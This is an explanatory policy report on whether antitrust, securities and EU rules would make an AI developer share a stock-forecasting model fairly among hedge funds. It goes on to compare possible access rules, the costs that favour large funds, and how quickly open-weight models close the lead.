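Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York State, and a 1996 law required it to share the network with competitors. The competitors complained that Verizon left many of their orders unfilled, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that was a customer of AT&T, one of the competitors, then sued Verizon under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. All nine Supreme Court justices ruled against the law firm.

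Section 2 allows a company to have a monopoly, so a plaintiff must also show that the company did something anticompetitive to get or keep it. The justices were reluctant to count a refusal to share as anticompetitive, because they thought forced sharing can discourage companies from building anything worth sharing and requires judges to set prices and terms. They also approved of letting a company charge monopoly prices "at least for a short period", because the prospect of doing so encourages innovation. A developer with a six-month lead would cite that passage in its defense.

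Some lower courts had developed an "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something its competitors cannot do without. The U.S. Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and declined to adopt or reject it.

### When a refusal becomes illegal

The main exception comes from a dispute between ski resorts. One company owned three of the four mountain areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. They sold a joint ticket for years, until the larger company cancelled it. It refused to restore the ticket even when the smaller company in effect offered to buy its tickets at full retail price. In 1985, the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for the smaller company. The larger one had given up easy sales, apparently to hurt a competitor.

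Verizon's case was different because Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily and did not sell the disputed parts to the public. The justices also described the Aspen decision as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

A hedge fund would have trouble using the Aspen exception against a developer that only sells software, because the fund is a customer, not a competitor, and the developer gains nothing by weakening it. The case would be quite close to Aspen if the developer sold the model to everyone for a month, then started its own trading fund and cut off every other hedge fund while still selling to law firms at the usual price. The developer would then have ended a profitable arrangement, refused to sell to competitors even at its retail price, and denied them a product it still sells to others.

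If the developer had kept the model in-house from the start, its position would be much more like Verizon's. The law therefore gives developers a reason never to put a model on sale if they may want to trade with it themselves.

An excluded fund would also have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, which depends on how the court defines the market. If the market is general-purpose AI, several companies compete and probably none has a monopoly. If the market is only models that trade this well, the developer has all of it, but perhaps for only six months. Courts usually look for lasting power.

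One part of the Verizon decision would help the fund. The justices thought antitrust law had little to add because telephone regulators were already enforcing a duty to share. No regulator enforces such a duty on AI developers, so a court might see more need to step in. The law could also change. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, criticised the decision for marginalising refusal-to-deal claims.

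### Exclusive contracts

If the large fund pays the developer not to sell to anyone else, their agreement falls under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone has a monopoly. But courts allow most exclusive deals between a supplier and a customer. For example, a carmaker can promise a dealer not to supply any other dealer in town, because buyers can still choose another make.

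The court would ask whether the deal harmed competition as a whole. The large fund's lawyers could reply that thousands of firms trade shares, and that one of them doing better is a normal result of competition. The excluded fund's best evidence might be the price. In Kyle's market, when a second customer gets access, the first loses more than the second gains. If the large fund paid more for exclusivity than any competitor would have paid for access, it was paying partly to keep others out. That would make the deal harder to present as an ordinary purchase, though it would not prove the deal illegal.

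A developer takes a bigger risk if it restricts what its customers may buy elsewhere. *Unilateral Refusals* (Collins, 2014), a set of Yale Law School lecture slides, lists several exceptions to the Colgate rule, including a seller's threat not to deal with anyone who deals with a named competitor. The example is a 1951 case in which an Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. A developer would be doing much the same if it offered its model only to funds that stopped using a rival's model. Collins also lists discriminatory refusals as an exception, but qualifies this with "perhaps".

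Eleven consumers sued Microsoft over its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, according to Inc. Russia. They said the deal had limited the supply of computing power and so raised the price of ChatGPT subscriptions. Their complaint was about the computing power OpenAI could buy, not about which customers it would sell to.

A separate American law, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, limits when a seller can charge competing customers different prices. It covers only goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to services. Access to a model over the internet is almost certainly a service, so the act probably wouldn't help the smaller fund.

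Even a weak claim might worry a developer, because a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses. In the earlier example of a model that forecasts 100 shares, a sole user makes $625 million in six months. If a second fund had also had the model, each would have made about $295 million. The excluded fund could claim that sum as its loss and, if it won, collect about $884 million, which is more than the sole user made. The case would probably take years, but damages would still be useful after the lead had gone, unlike a court order to supply the model.

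A saver whose pension fund lost money to the large hedge fund would have a much harder time suing. Three of the nine justices in the Verizon case would have dismissed it simply because the plaintiff was a customer of AT&T, the company that Verizon had harmed directly. The saver's connection to the developer is even more indirect, since the saver neither buys from the developer nor competes with it.

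### Dominant companies in Europe

The European Union puts heavier duties on a company with a dominant position in a market. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids abusing that position. The treaty's examples of abuse include giving trading partners different terms for equivalent transactions, which puts some at a competitive disadvantage. Selling the model to only one of two competing funds comes close to that description. Britain's Competition Act 1998 has nearly the same wording.

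Under EU law, a dominant seller's unequal terms are illegal only if they can distort competition between its customers. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2018, in a case that began with a complaint from MEO, a Portuguese television company that paid more than its competitor for music and performance rights. The court added that a dominant supplier usually has no interest in driving a customer out of the market if it doesn't compete with its customers. For most goods, it is hard to show how much a worse deal hurts a customer, but a trading firm could estimate the harm in dollars per day.

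A fund denied all access would face a stricter test, at least traditionally. In 1998, the same court considered a small Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. It held that refusing to supply a service is an abuse only if the service is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate all competition from the firm requesting it, and the supplier has no good justification. Hedge funds manage without the model today, so it would be hard to argue that the model is indispensable.

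The court relaxed that test in 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars, work with an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel. The judges ruled that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others' use as well as its own. A model that anyone can connect software to looks more like Android Auto than like a private delivery network. A developer could still try to justify a refusal, such as by citing security or a shortage of computing power.

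The European Commission would first have to show that the seller is dominant. A market share above 50% usually creates a presumption of dominance, so the definition of the market would matter as much as in America. Full investigations take years, but the Commission can impose temporary measures. It imposed them on the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, less than four months after opening a formal case, though it had not used that power in the previous 18 years.

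Britain also has a newer regime for very large technology companies. The Competition and Markets Authority can order such a company to trade on fair terms, but only after an investigation to decide whether it qualifies. The law allows nine months for the investigation, three months longer than the developer's lead.

### When developers agree with each other

Developers that restrict access together risk breaking antitrust law. In the Verizon case, the justices said two older decisions were different because competitors had acted jointly, which is more dangerous and easier for a court to remedy. One concerned the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, whose rules made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. In 1945, the Supreme Court found that those rules broke the Sherman Act. In such a case, a judge can order the group to admit outsiders on equal terms without having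 to set a price.

Suppose two developers have equally good trading models. If they compete for customers, they may end up selling to a hundred firms, which together make about $99,000 a day on the example share in the perfect-knowledge case. If the developers agree to sell to one firm each, the two firms together make $471,000 a day. The extra $372,000 comes from noise traders' losses. Such an agreement would be a cartel even if the developers described it as a safety measure.

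American courts are reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for an agreement among competitors. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures. The justices said the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Courts might also reject a safety defense from developers that agreed to restrict a trading model because they feared a crash.

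The four leading American developers are already defending a case of this kind. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

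The complaint focuses on 12 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). That day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other developers, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, responded in agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a worldwide effort.

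The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies agree on restraint instead of each taking responsibility. By the same reasoning, one developer acting alone could legally withhold a trading model, but four developers that agreed to withhold theirs could be sued.

The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly praise a competitor's idea have not necessarily promised to do anything, and companies can behave alike without conspiring. The July statement is probably weak evidence too, because American law generally protects people who ask the government to act, even when the action would reduce competition.

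Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government for a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety. Altman replied that they did not need to wait for one. The lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful about holding those discussions without a waiver. An informal request from officials, like the one that limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, would not by itself give competitors immunity for an agreement among themselves.

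Some cooperation would be much safer. Developers could publish research on how to measure herding, or each tell a regulator how much trading follows its model. The risk arises when they discuss with each other which customers to serve, at what price or how soon.

### Why stock exchanges have to be fair

American stock exchanges have the kind of duty the smaller fund wants the developer to have. In 1975, Congress decided that the country's separate markets should work as one national system where investors could see prices from every market. Each exchange therefore sends its best quotes and completed trades to a combined public feed.

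Exchanges can also sell data directly to customers. Rule 603(a) of the SEC's Regulation NMS requires an exchange, broker or dealer that distributes information about quotes or trades to do so on terms that are "not unreasonably discriminatory" (FindLaw, 2025).

The New York Stock Exchange broke that rule, apparently without meaning to favour anyone. Between 2008 and 2010, two of its private feeds delivered data before the exchange sent the same data to the public feed. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Pays SEC $5 Million Settlement Over Datafeed Timings* attributes the gap to a software problem and to internal systems that gave one private feed a shorter path. An SEC official quoted in Financial Advisor's *NYSE Penalized by SEC for Giving Head Start on Trading Data* compared the public feed to "ground-shipping" and the private ones to "next-day air".

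The exchange paid $5 million in September 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC, and NYSE Euronext* (2012), also named the parent company, whose staff ran the systems, according to NYU's *New York Stock Exchange LLC*.

The SEC has enforced rules on contracts and prices too. FindKnowDo's *SEC Charges NYSE, NYSE Arca and NYSE MKT for Failure to Operate* describes a later $4.5 million settlement, partly over the different terms the New York exchange gave customers for placing their computers next to its own. In 2022, the SEC rejected proposed data fees because the exchanges had not shown that the fees were fair. An exchange therefore has to justify its terms, whereas a developer can leave it to an excluded customer to prove that something is wrong.

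Rule 603(a) would not apply to the developer because it is not an exchange, broker or dealer, and a forecast is not a quote or a trade. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action by Delegated Authority* (2008) explains that SEC rules do not require even exchanges to publish data beyond the core quotes and trades, such as the full list of waiting orders.

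American law sometimes requires a private business to grant access fairly once enough trading depends on it. For example, a private trading platform that handles at least 5% of the volume in a stock over several months must set written standards for access and apply them fairly. But the rule counts only trades that take place on the platform, so trades made elsewhere on an AI model's advice would not count.

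Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") is narrower than its name suggests. If a company with publicly traded shares tells certain investors or brokers something important about itself, it must also tell the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. The SEC adopted the regulation in 2000 in response to companies that gave favoured analysts early news about their profits.

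Once Anthropic or OpenAI has public shareholders, Regulation FD will cover what it tells investors about its own business. If its finance chief privately told a hedge fund that a new model would double revenue, the company would have to publish the news, unless the fund had agreed to keep it confidential. But the rule would not cover selling the fund a model that forecasts other companies' share prices, because that sale is not a disclosure about the developer.

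### The two-second head start

The closest precedent for a developer may be the University of Michigan's survey of how confident Americans are about the economy, the results of which can move share prices. Thomson Reuters paid for the exclusive right to distribute the results, and some of its clients paid extra to get them two seconds early, according to CBS News. The Baron's *Thomson Reuters loses early release survey to Bloomberg* (2014) reported that those clients received the results at 9:54:58 am and ordinary subscribers received them at 9:55. Everyone else received them at 10:00.

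In July 2013, Thomson Reuters agreed to stop selling the two-second lead while New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman investigated. He argued that two seconds was more than enough for high-frequency traders, whose computers can place huge numbers of orders in that time. He later called practices like selling this lead "Insider Trading 2.0".

Schneiderman did not name any law that Thomson Reuters had broken when he announced the agreement, and The Baron, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described the early release as legal. But New York's Martin Act lets the attorney general pursue securities fraud without proving intent to deceive, which may help explain why the company gave way.

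The agreement made paying subscribers equal to each other, but they still got the results five minutes before the public. That gap closed only after Bloomberg won the contract in 2014 and agreed to send its clients the results when the university posted them on its website.

Like Thomson Reuters, a developer would be a private company with every right to sell its market-moving information. So a determined state official might be able to stop an exclusive deal that no rule clearly forbids, especially if the developer was about to go public. But the remedy would be harder to design. Schneiderman could ask Thomson Reuters to send every subscriber the same number in the same second, whereas if two funds get a model on the same day, the one with better data and more computing power may still get much more out of it.

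### Would the developer be an investment adviser?

Under a 1940 American law, anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay is an investment adviser and usually has to register. The law excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The U.S. Supreme Court explained how far the exclusion goes in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

The SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's investment advisory firm in 1981, after he had been convicted of taking a client's money and stealing from a bank, among other things. He went on selling newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC tried to stop him, but the Supreme Court ruled that he was a publisher because his newsletters went to the general public and gave everyone the same advice, and he had no hidden stake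 in the shares he recommended.

Lowe also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. A lower court had barred him from giving advice by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not challenge its ruling that he could not run a hotline for personalised advice.

An AI model can resemble either the newsletter or the hotline. If it sends every subscriber the same daily list of shares, its developer looks like a publisher. If a saver describes their age, debts and pension and asks what to buy, the answer is personal advice of the kind Congress wanted to regulate. The developer could reply that it sells a general-purpose tool and is not in the business of advising on securities, but that argument would be weaker if the developer advertised the model's trading skill.

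A developer that sold access to only a few hedge funds would find it harder to claim the publisher's exclusion, because its model would not have a general circulation. A developer that traded on its own forecasts would also find it harder, because it would not be disinterested. Either would be more likely to count as an adviser than a developer that sold the same forecasts to everyone.

Registration would still not help the smaller fund get access. An adviser owes loyalty to its clients, must tell them about conflicts of interest and cannot cheat them, but it can choose which clients to take. Under adviser law, the smaller fund would have good grounds for complaint if the developer accepted both funds and secretly sent its forecasts to the larger one first, but few if the developer refused to take it as a client.

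### Could a forecast be inside information?

A forecast that only one fund has is not public, and if it is good enough, other investors would want to know it. But in the United States, trading on material non-public information is illegal only if someone breaches a duty. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* traces this to how the law developed. The main rule, which the SEC wrote in the 1940s, bans fraud but doesn't mention insider trading, so courts have had to decide when silence counts as deception.

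The Supreme Court has held that people who trade with each other generally have no duty to share what they know. Company insiders do owe their shareholders that duty. In 1997, the Court extended liability to outsiders who misuse information in breach of a duty to its source. The defendant, James O'Hagan, was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover. He traded on the plan, although he was not working on the deal.

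If a developer sells a fund a forecast that its model produced from public company reports, nobody has deceived the source of the information, because the source is the developer and it agreed to the sale. The saver on the other side of the trade has lost money to someone better informed, which is legal. Manabat found no American statute or SEC rule on insider trading that deals specifically with AI.

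An employee who secretly used an unreleased model to trade would be in a worse legal position. If company rules forbade it, the employee would be taking confidential information from an employer to trade, much as O'Hagan did. The same reasoning would probably cover an employee who bet against Thomson Reuters knowing that Anthropic was about to launch its legal plug-in. But employees would not be deceiving a developer that openly let them trade on the model's forecasts.

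The law would also apply if the model passed on somebody else's secrets. Suppose a bank gives the model documents about a planned merger, and the model then uses them to answer a hedge fund's question. The answer would no longer be based only on public information, and the fund could be liable if it knew the source.

### Goldman's favoured clients

Even a firm's own opinions can be inside information if enough investors follow them. In 2006, the investment bank Goldman Sachs began holding weekly "huddles", in which its research analysts gave the firm's traders their best short-term ideas. From January 2007, analysts also phoned about 180 hedge funds and investment managers with ideas from the huddles. Goldman called this the Asymmetric Service Initiative and chose the clients by how much they paid, or might pay, in trading commissions.

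The problem was that the same analysts published ratings that could move share prices. The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2012) describes an analyst who discussed a company in a huddle after he had proposed downgrading it. According to the script, he expected certain companies, including that one, to be "under pressure". He cut its rating to "sell" the next day. Between January 2007 and August 2009, analysts changed ratings hundreds of times within five business days of a huddle that had covered the share.

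Massachusetts acted first. In June 2011, it fined Goldman $10 million under a state law against "unethical or dishonest conduct" in the securities business, according to Galloway and Fries, lawyers at Goodwin Procter. The state's chief securities regulator, William Galvin, complained that some Massachusetts pension funds had not received the calls. WBUR's *Goldman Sachs Fined* (2011) noted that the state had not found fraud.

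The federal penalty followed in April 2012, when Goldman agreed to pay $22 million, half of it to an industry regulator, according to the SEC (2012). The SEC relied on section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires brokers to guard against the misuse of material non-public information. Goldman's policies let analysts share "short-term" ideas with selected clients but did not define the term, and some analysts thought it could mean as long as 11 months. Its surveillance was also weak, because the system raised an alert only if an active institutional client made at least $3 million by trading ahead of a change.

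The SEC penalised Goldman for failing to guard against the risk that analysts would leak ratings. It did not need to prove that any analyst had done so, and it did not prove it. Neither regulator banned unequal service as such. Under the Massachusetts settlement, Goldman could still give larger clients better research as long as it disclosed the different levels of service. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer favour the large fund over the smaller one as long as it disclosed the difference.

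Section 15(g) does not apply to a developer that is not a broker or dealer, though it would apply to a bank that used the developer's model. The case is more relevant to what counts as inside information. If millions of savers act on a model's daily recommendations, a recommendation can move a share price even when it is wrong, just as a Goldman rating could. A hedge fund that saw the recommendations half an hour early could buy before the savers did. The developer would be selling advance notice of its own customers' trades, which would be much harder to defend than selling a forecast.

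European law might catch that sale more easily. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain largely kept after leaving the union, anyone who knows or should know that they have inside information must not trade on it, even if nobody breached a duty. The regulation's introductory text says that research based on public data is not normally inside information. But it may count as inside information if it can affect prices and either the market routinely expects it or it comes from a recognised commentator. That exception probably wouldn't cover a little-known model, but it might cover one with millions of followers.

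### Rules for critical suppliers

The remaining rules that might require equal treatment are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which concerns the reliability of critical technology suppliers. Regulators check how these suppliers handle security, outages, testing and data recovery. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 entries, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To decide which suppliers are critical, regulators consider how many important financial firms rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. The act does not require a supplier to accept every firm as a customer or to offer them all the same terms.

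Britain's rules for "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if the failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must manage its risks, test its systems and report serious incidents.

It must also act with integrity and with due skill and care. A regulator might argue that a developer lacked integrity if it lied to one bank about what another was getting. But the list has no equivalent of the principle that British financial firms must treat their customers fairly. The omission makes sense for a cloud provider, which normally wants as many customers as it can get.

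These rules could help a fund that already had the model. A critical supplier in Britain has to plan for the end of its services so that customers can keep their data and continue operating. Such a plan would have been useful to a trading firm that relied on Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it off in June 2026. The rules would not help the smaller fund in the original example, because it never had the model.

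## Which rules for sharing out access could work?

Existing law would rarely make a developer serve both the large fund and its smaller rival, so a rule for sharing out access would have to come from the developer, a contract it signs or a new law. Six rules seem worth considering, and a developer could combine several of them. Same-day release and a ban on trading by the developer seem the most workable together, although they do little about herding and would still leave the large fund ahead.

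| Rule | Who decides | Who gains most | Main cost | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to all on the same day | The developer | Smaller funds and savers, compared with an exclusive sale | Many traders switch to one model at once | Long private "tests", or a very high price |
| Early access with a fixed end date | The developer, perhaps with officials | The first customers | Other traders' losses until the date | Starting again with the next model |
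| A limited number of auctioned licences | Whoever runs the auction | The seller | Small funds cannot afford to bid | Front companies, resold forecasts |
| Regulators test first | A regulator with a new legal power | Anyone a crash would hurt | Delay for every use of the model | Launching abroad |
| Vetted access with records and trading limits | The developer | Large firms with compliance staff | Paperwork and loss of secrecy | Placing orders somewhere else |
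| No trading by the developer or its staff | The developer's board, or a legislature | Customers and savers | The developer's possible trading profit | Relatives and sister companies |

### Who goes first

Same-day release is easy to check, because an excluded fund would know at once that it had no access. But outside firms help test the model in the weeks before launch, and a trading firm that had the example model to itself for four weeks would make about $100 million. The developer could avoid this by having testers put fixed questions to the model on the developer's computers, without live market data. The developer would also need to set an affordable public price, because a subscription at $10 million a year would shut out the smaller fund almost as effectively as refusing it access, even if anyone could buy one from the first day.

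Early access with a fixed end date lets the developer find faults while few people rely on the model. It also delays much of the market following the same advice, and it limits how much early users gain. If 20 firms have the example model for four weeks, each makes about $2 million, compared with $13 million over the full six months.

But the end date does little if the same customers also get early access to the next model. Going by the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks after Fable 5. If releases kept that pace and the same customers got each model 12 weeks early, they would never lose their lead. The developer could instead draw lots among qualified customers before each release, which would also make lobbying for a place pointless.

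An auction would at least show what the advantage is worth. For the example model, a single six-month licence would be worth up to $625 million. Ten licences would be worth about $359 million in total, and a hundred about $124 million. A seller that could choose the number of licences after seeing the bids would therefore sell only one, so someone who doesn't receive the money should set the number before the auction. Each owner should also get only one licence, because a fund that already had one could profit by buying a second and leaving it unused.

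If a government ran the auction, as governments do for radio frequencies, it could spend the proceeds on the public. This would return some of the money that savers lost, though foreign savers would get nothing. But a government would need a new law to auction access to a private company's model, and the smaller fund would probably be outbid by a rival that could use the forecasts to trade more shares with more capital.

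A testing period for regulators would suit some questions better than others. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. A week later, two government testing units, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could work quickly because they already had hacking challenges with known solutions. Share price forecasts can't be checked until the prices are known, so a convincing test of trading skill could take three months.

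In 30 days, though, a regulator could measure how often the model gives different users the same advice and how it reacts to fake headlines, which are the main things it would need to know about herding. But the delay would hold up every other use of the model, and the regulator's own staff would need to be banned from trading. A foreign developer might not wait. Kimi K3 was already on sale when the British and American testers published their results.

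### Rules about using the model

Under vetted access, the developer would check each customer, record who used the model and when, and limit how much they could trade on its advice. The records would mainly help investigators, who could compare them with trades. Funds would object to handing over their questions, which might reveal what they were about to buy. As a compromise, each fund could keep the full record and give the developer only a digital fingerprint of it, so any later change could be detected.

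Many customers may not be ready to keep such records. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports an informal LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals said they had no working framework for governing AI agents. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is rough. Similarly, in regulatory filings, only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it.

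A trading limit for each customer would not prevent herding by itself. If one customer buys 1% of a day's trading in the example share, the square-root rule predicts that the price will move by about 0.2%. If a hundred customers each buy that much, their orders equal a normal day's trading and move the price by 2%. The limit would therefore have to apply to customers' combined orders. A developer could not enforce such a limit because it sees only its own customers' questions, but a securities regulator that received orders from every broker might be able to.

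The ban on trading by the developer and its staff would require the least sacrifice, since a developer with hedge funds as customers already has a commercial reason not to trade against them. A company could adopt it now through its board and its employment contracts. Staff could still own index funds, and could trade individual shares with prior approval. An employee might pass forecasts to a relative, but that would break a clear rule.

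Deciding which companies a legal ban should cover is harder. Hedgeweek's *The blurring lines between hedge funds and AI labs* describes hedge funds that are becoming AI developers. DeepSeek came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, the hedge fund Numerai runs its own language models, and Millennium was looking to set up an AI research lab. A ban on trading by anyone who trains a model would outlaw some of these businesses. If the ban covered only companies that sell models, a fund could still train a model and trade on it, as long as it didn't sell the model.

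The narrower ban would still be useful because it would stop a supplier from trading against its own customers. It would have to cover parent companies and common owners, or DeepSeek could comply while High-Flyer kept trading with DeepSeek's models.

### When a trading question looks like ordinary work

A developer that sold the model for every use except trading would have to recognise when a customer was asking for help with a trade. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) lists several things language models can do for investors: review documents, compare securities, analyse what companies say, monitor the news and generate trading signals. Only the last is plainly for trading, and a bank deciding whether to lend to a company might ask for any of the others.

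Richard Craib, Numerai's founder, told Hedgeweek that a quantitative fund takes in data and produces returns, with software, risk modelling and mathematics in between. "All of that middle can be executed by an LLM [large language model]," he said. Craib runs an AI-based fund and so has reason to think this, but his description shows how a fund could get around a ban on trading questions.

The fund could first ask the model which of 500 companies had become more cautious about demand since their last earnings calls. It could then ask it to write a program that turns the answers into scores, and later to help combine the scores so that no single industry dominates. The fund's own software would place the orders, and none of the three requests would mention a trade.

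An automatic filter would mostly block the wrong requests. If 1% of a million financial requests were for trading, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would stop 9,000 trading requests and 49,500 ordinary ones. About 85% of the requests it blocked would therefore be ordinary. Even these assumptions are optimistic, because a fund and a lender could send exactly the same words.

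Removing the skill during training looks no easier. Moonshot took hacking-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), the model still scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data. To do the same for trading, a developer would have to remove much of the model's knowledge of accounting, statistics and business news. Moonshot was advertising K3.1 Pro for financial research, so removing that knowledge would have taken away a selling point.

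A developer would therefore do better to restrict which accounts can use the model than which questions they can ask, although refusing to serve a hedge fund at all would also deny access to the fund's lawyers and programmers.

### The same subscription, different results

Even if both funds got the model on the same morning, the large one would probably make more money with it. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs computer-driven share investing at Jupiter Asset Management, told Hedgeweek that his team had been collecting data live for 20 years. The data include records of what the team's own trades cost, which nobody else can buy. If the model forecasts that a share will rise by 0.5%, a fund with such records can tell whether buying and selling it will cost 0.3% or 0.6%, and skip the trade if it would lose money.

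Jupiter pays for this out of a $30 billion business. Alentorn said that the same set-up would be very expensive to finance if the team started now. Hedgeweek reported that Millennium's planned AI lab would probably cost $100 million a year. That is a third of 1% of $30 billion, but 10% of a $1 billion fund's assets. George Kailias, who founded the AI-based hedge fund Aethon, said that for small firms "the cost-benefit just isn't there".

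Computing widens the gap further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists a launch price of $15 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model writes. Suppose an AI agent doing research writes a million tokens a day. A small fund with ten agents would pay $150 a day for their output, while a large fund could run 10,000 agents for $150,000 a day, or about $37.5 million over a trading year. At the same price per token, the large fund could test a thousand times as many ideas.

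Most of those ideas would be worthless, and about 500 out of every 10,000 bad ones would look statistically significant by luck. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI models have seen a huge amount of awful trading research and little, if any, that is good. So extra computing alone may mostly turn up false patterns, though a fund with 20 years of its own data is better at identifying them.

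JP Morgan Asset Management is more hopeful. In its outlook for late 2026, it said that AI-assisted coding and rented computing had "lowered barriers for emerging talent". This could be true even if Alentorn is right, because it may have become easier to start a fund but not to beat the established ones. Alentorn works for an established firm, so he has some interest in saying that newcomers will struggle.

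CFA Institute combines the two views, predicting that AI in general will lead to a "tiered information environment". More people will get basic analytical tools, but firms that also have their own models, exclusive data and better trading systems will gain the most. Sheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found no significant gain for smaller hedge funds in a period when anyone could subscribe to ChatGPT.

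A developer could narrow the gap in computing by limiting how much each financial firm may use the model during the first few months. The large fund might get around the limit by opening accounts through other companies it owned. Access rules also wouldn't make Jupiter share its 20 years of data.

### Kimi K3 and the length of a lead

An exclusive deal is worth little once anyone can download an equally good model, and Kimi K3 showed how soon that can happen. Moonshot announced that it would publish the model's weights, the files needed to run it, by 27 July, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirmed their release.

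Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

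On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on general ability. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model had matched its score on a general index. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

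The gap varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking. The British and American testers had found that K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 test tasks, while the best American models achieved it on about 20.

The gap looks much smaller in finance. K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 on the Frontier Finance benchmark, compared with 60.8 for Fable 5.1, 56.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 45.0 for GPT-6 Astra, according to a table in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that a model from Tencent came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals. These results suggest that a lead in trading might not outlast a lead in general ability, although good financial research does not guarantee profitable trades.

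The gap may also be growing again. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware reported estimates that it could reach nine months. This is partly because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American developers have made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) harder. On a different index from Raschka's, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, although the index's methods had recently changed.

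These figures could mislead anyone planning an access rule, because they measure how quickly open-weight developers match models that the public can use. Rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers, which is called distillation. If a developer gave its trading model to only three hedge funds, rivals would have far fewer answers to learn from, so the model's lead might last longer than three months.

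If an equally good open-weight model did arrive after three months, a sole user of the example model would make roughly half of the $625 million. But the other funds would not catch up that day, because they would need time to switch. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 paper on open-weight releases, distinguishes this switching time from the gap between release dates. The paper is mostly about security, but the distinction matters for trading too.

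Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. K3.1 Pro's files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. A large fund with its own data centre might have the model working within days, while the smaller fund would probably have to rent it from a hosting company and trust that company with its questions. The smaller fund would still lack its rival's data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that open-weight competition puts pressure mainly on the model itself, and less on advantages such as proprietary data and customer relationships.

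Open weights would also end most of the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can stop hosting a model, which makes it harder to find, but its developer cannot make people install a fix. The developer also could not keep records of everyone's use or limit their trades. Limits that brokers apply to customers' orders would still work, because a broker can stop an order without knowing which model suggested it. A regulator worried about herding would therefore do better to have brokers apply its limits from the start.

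### What three published proposals would add

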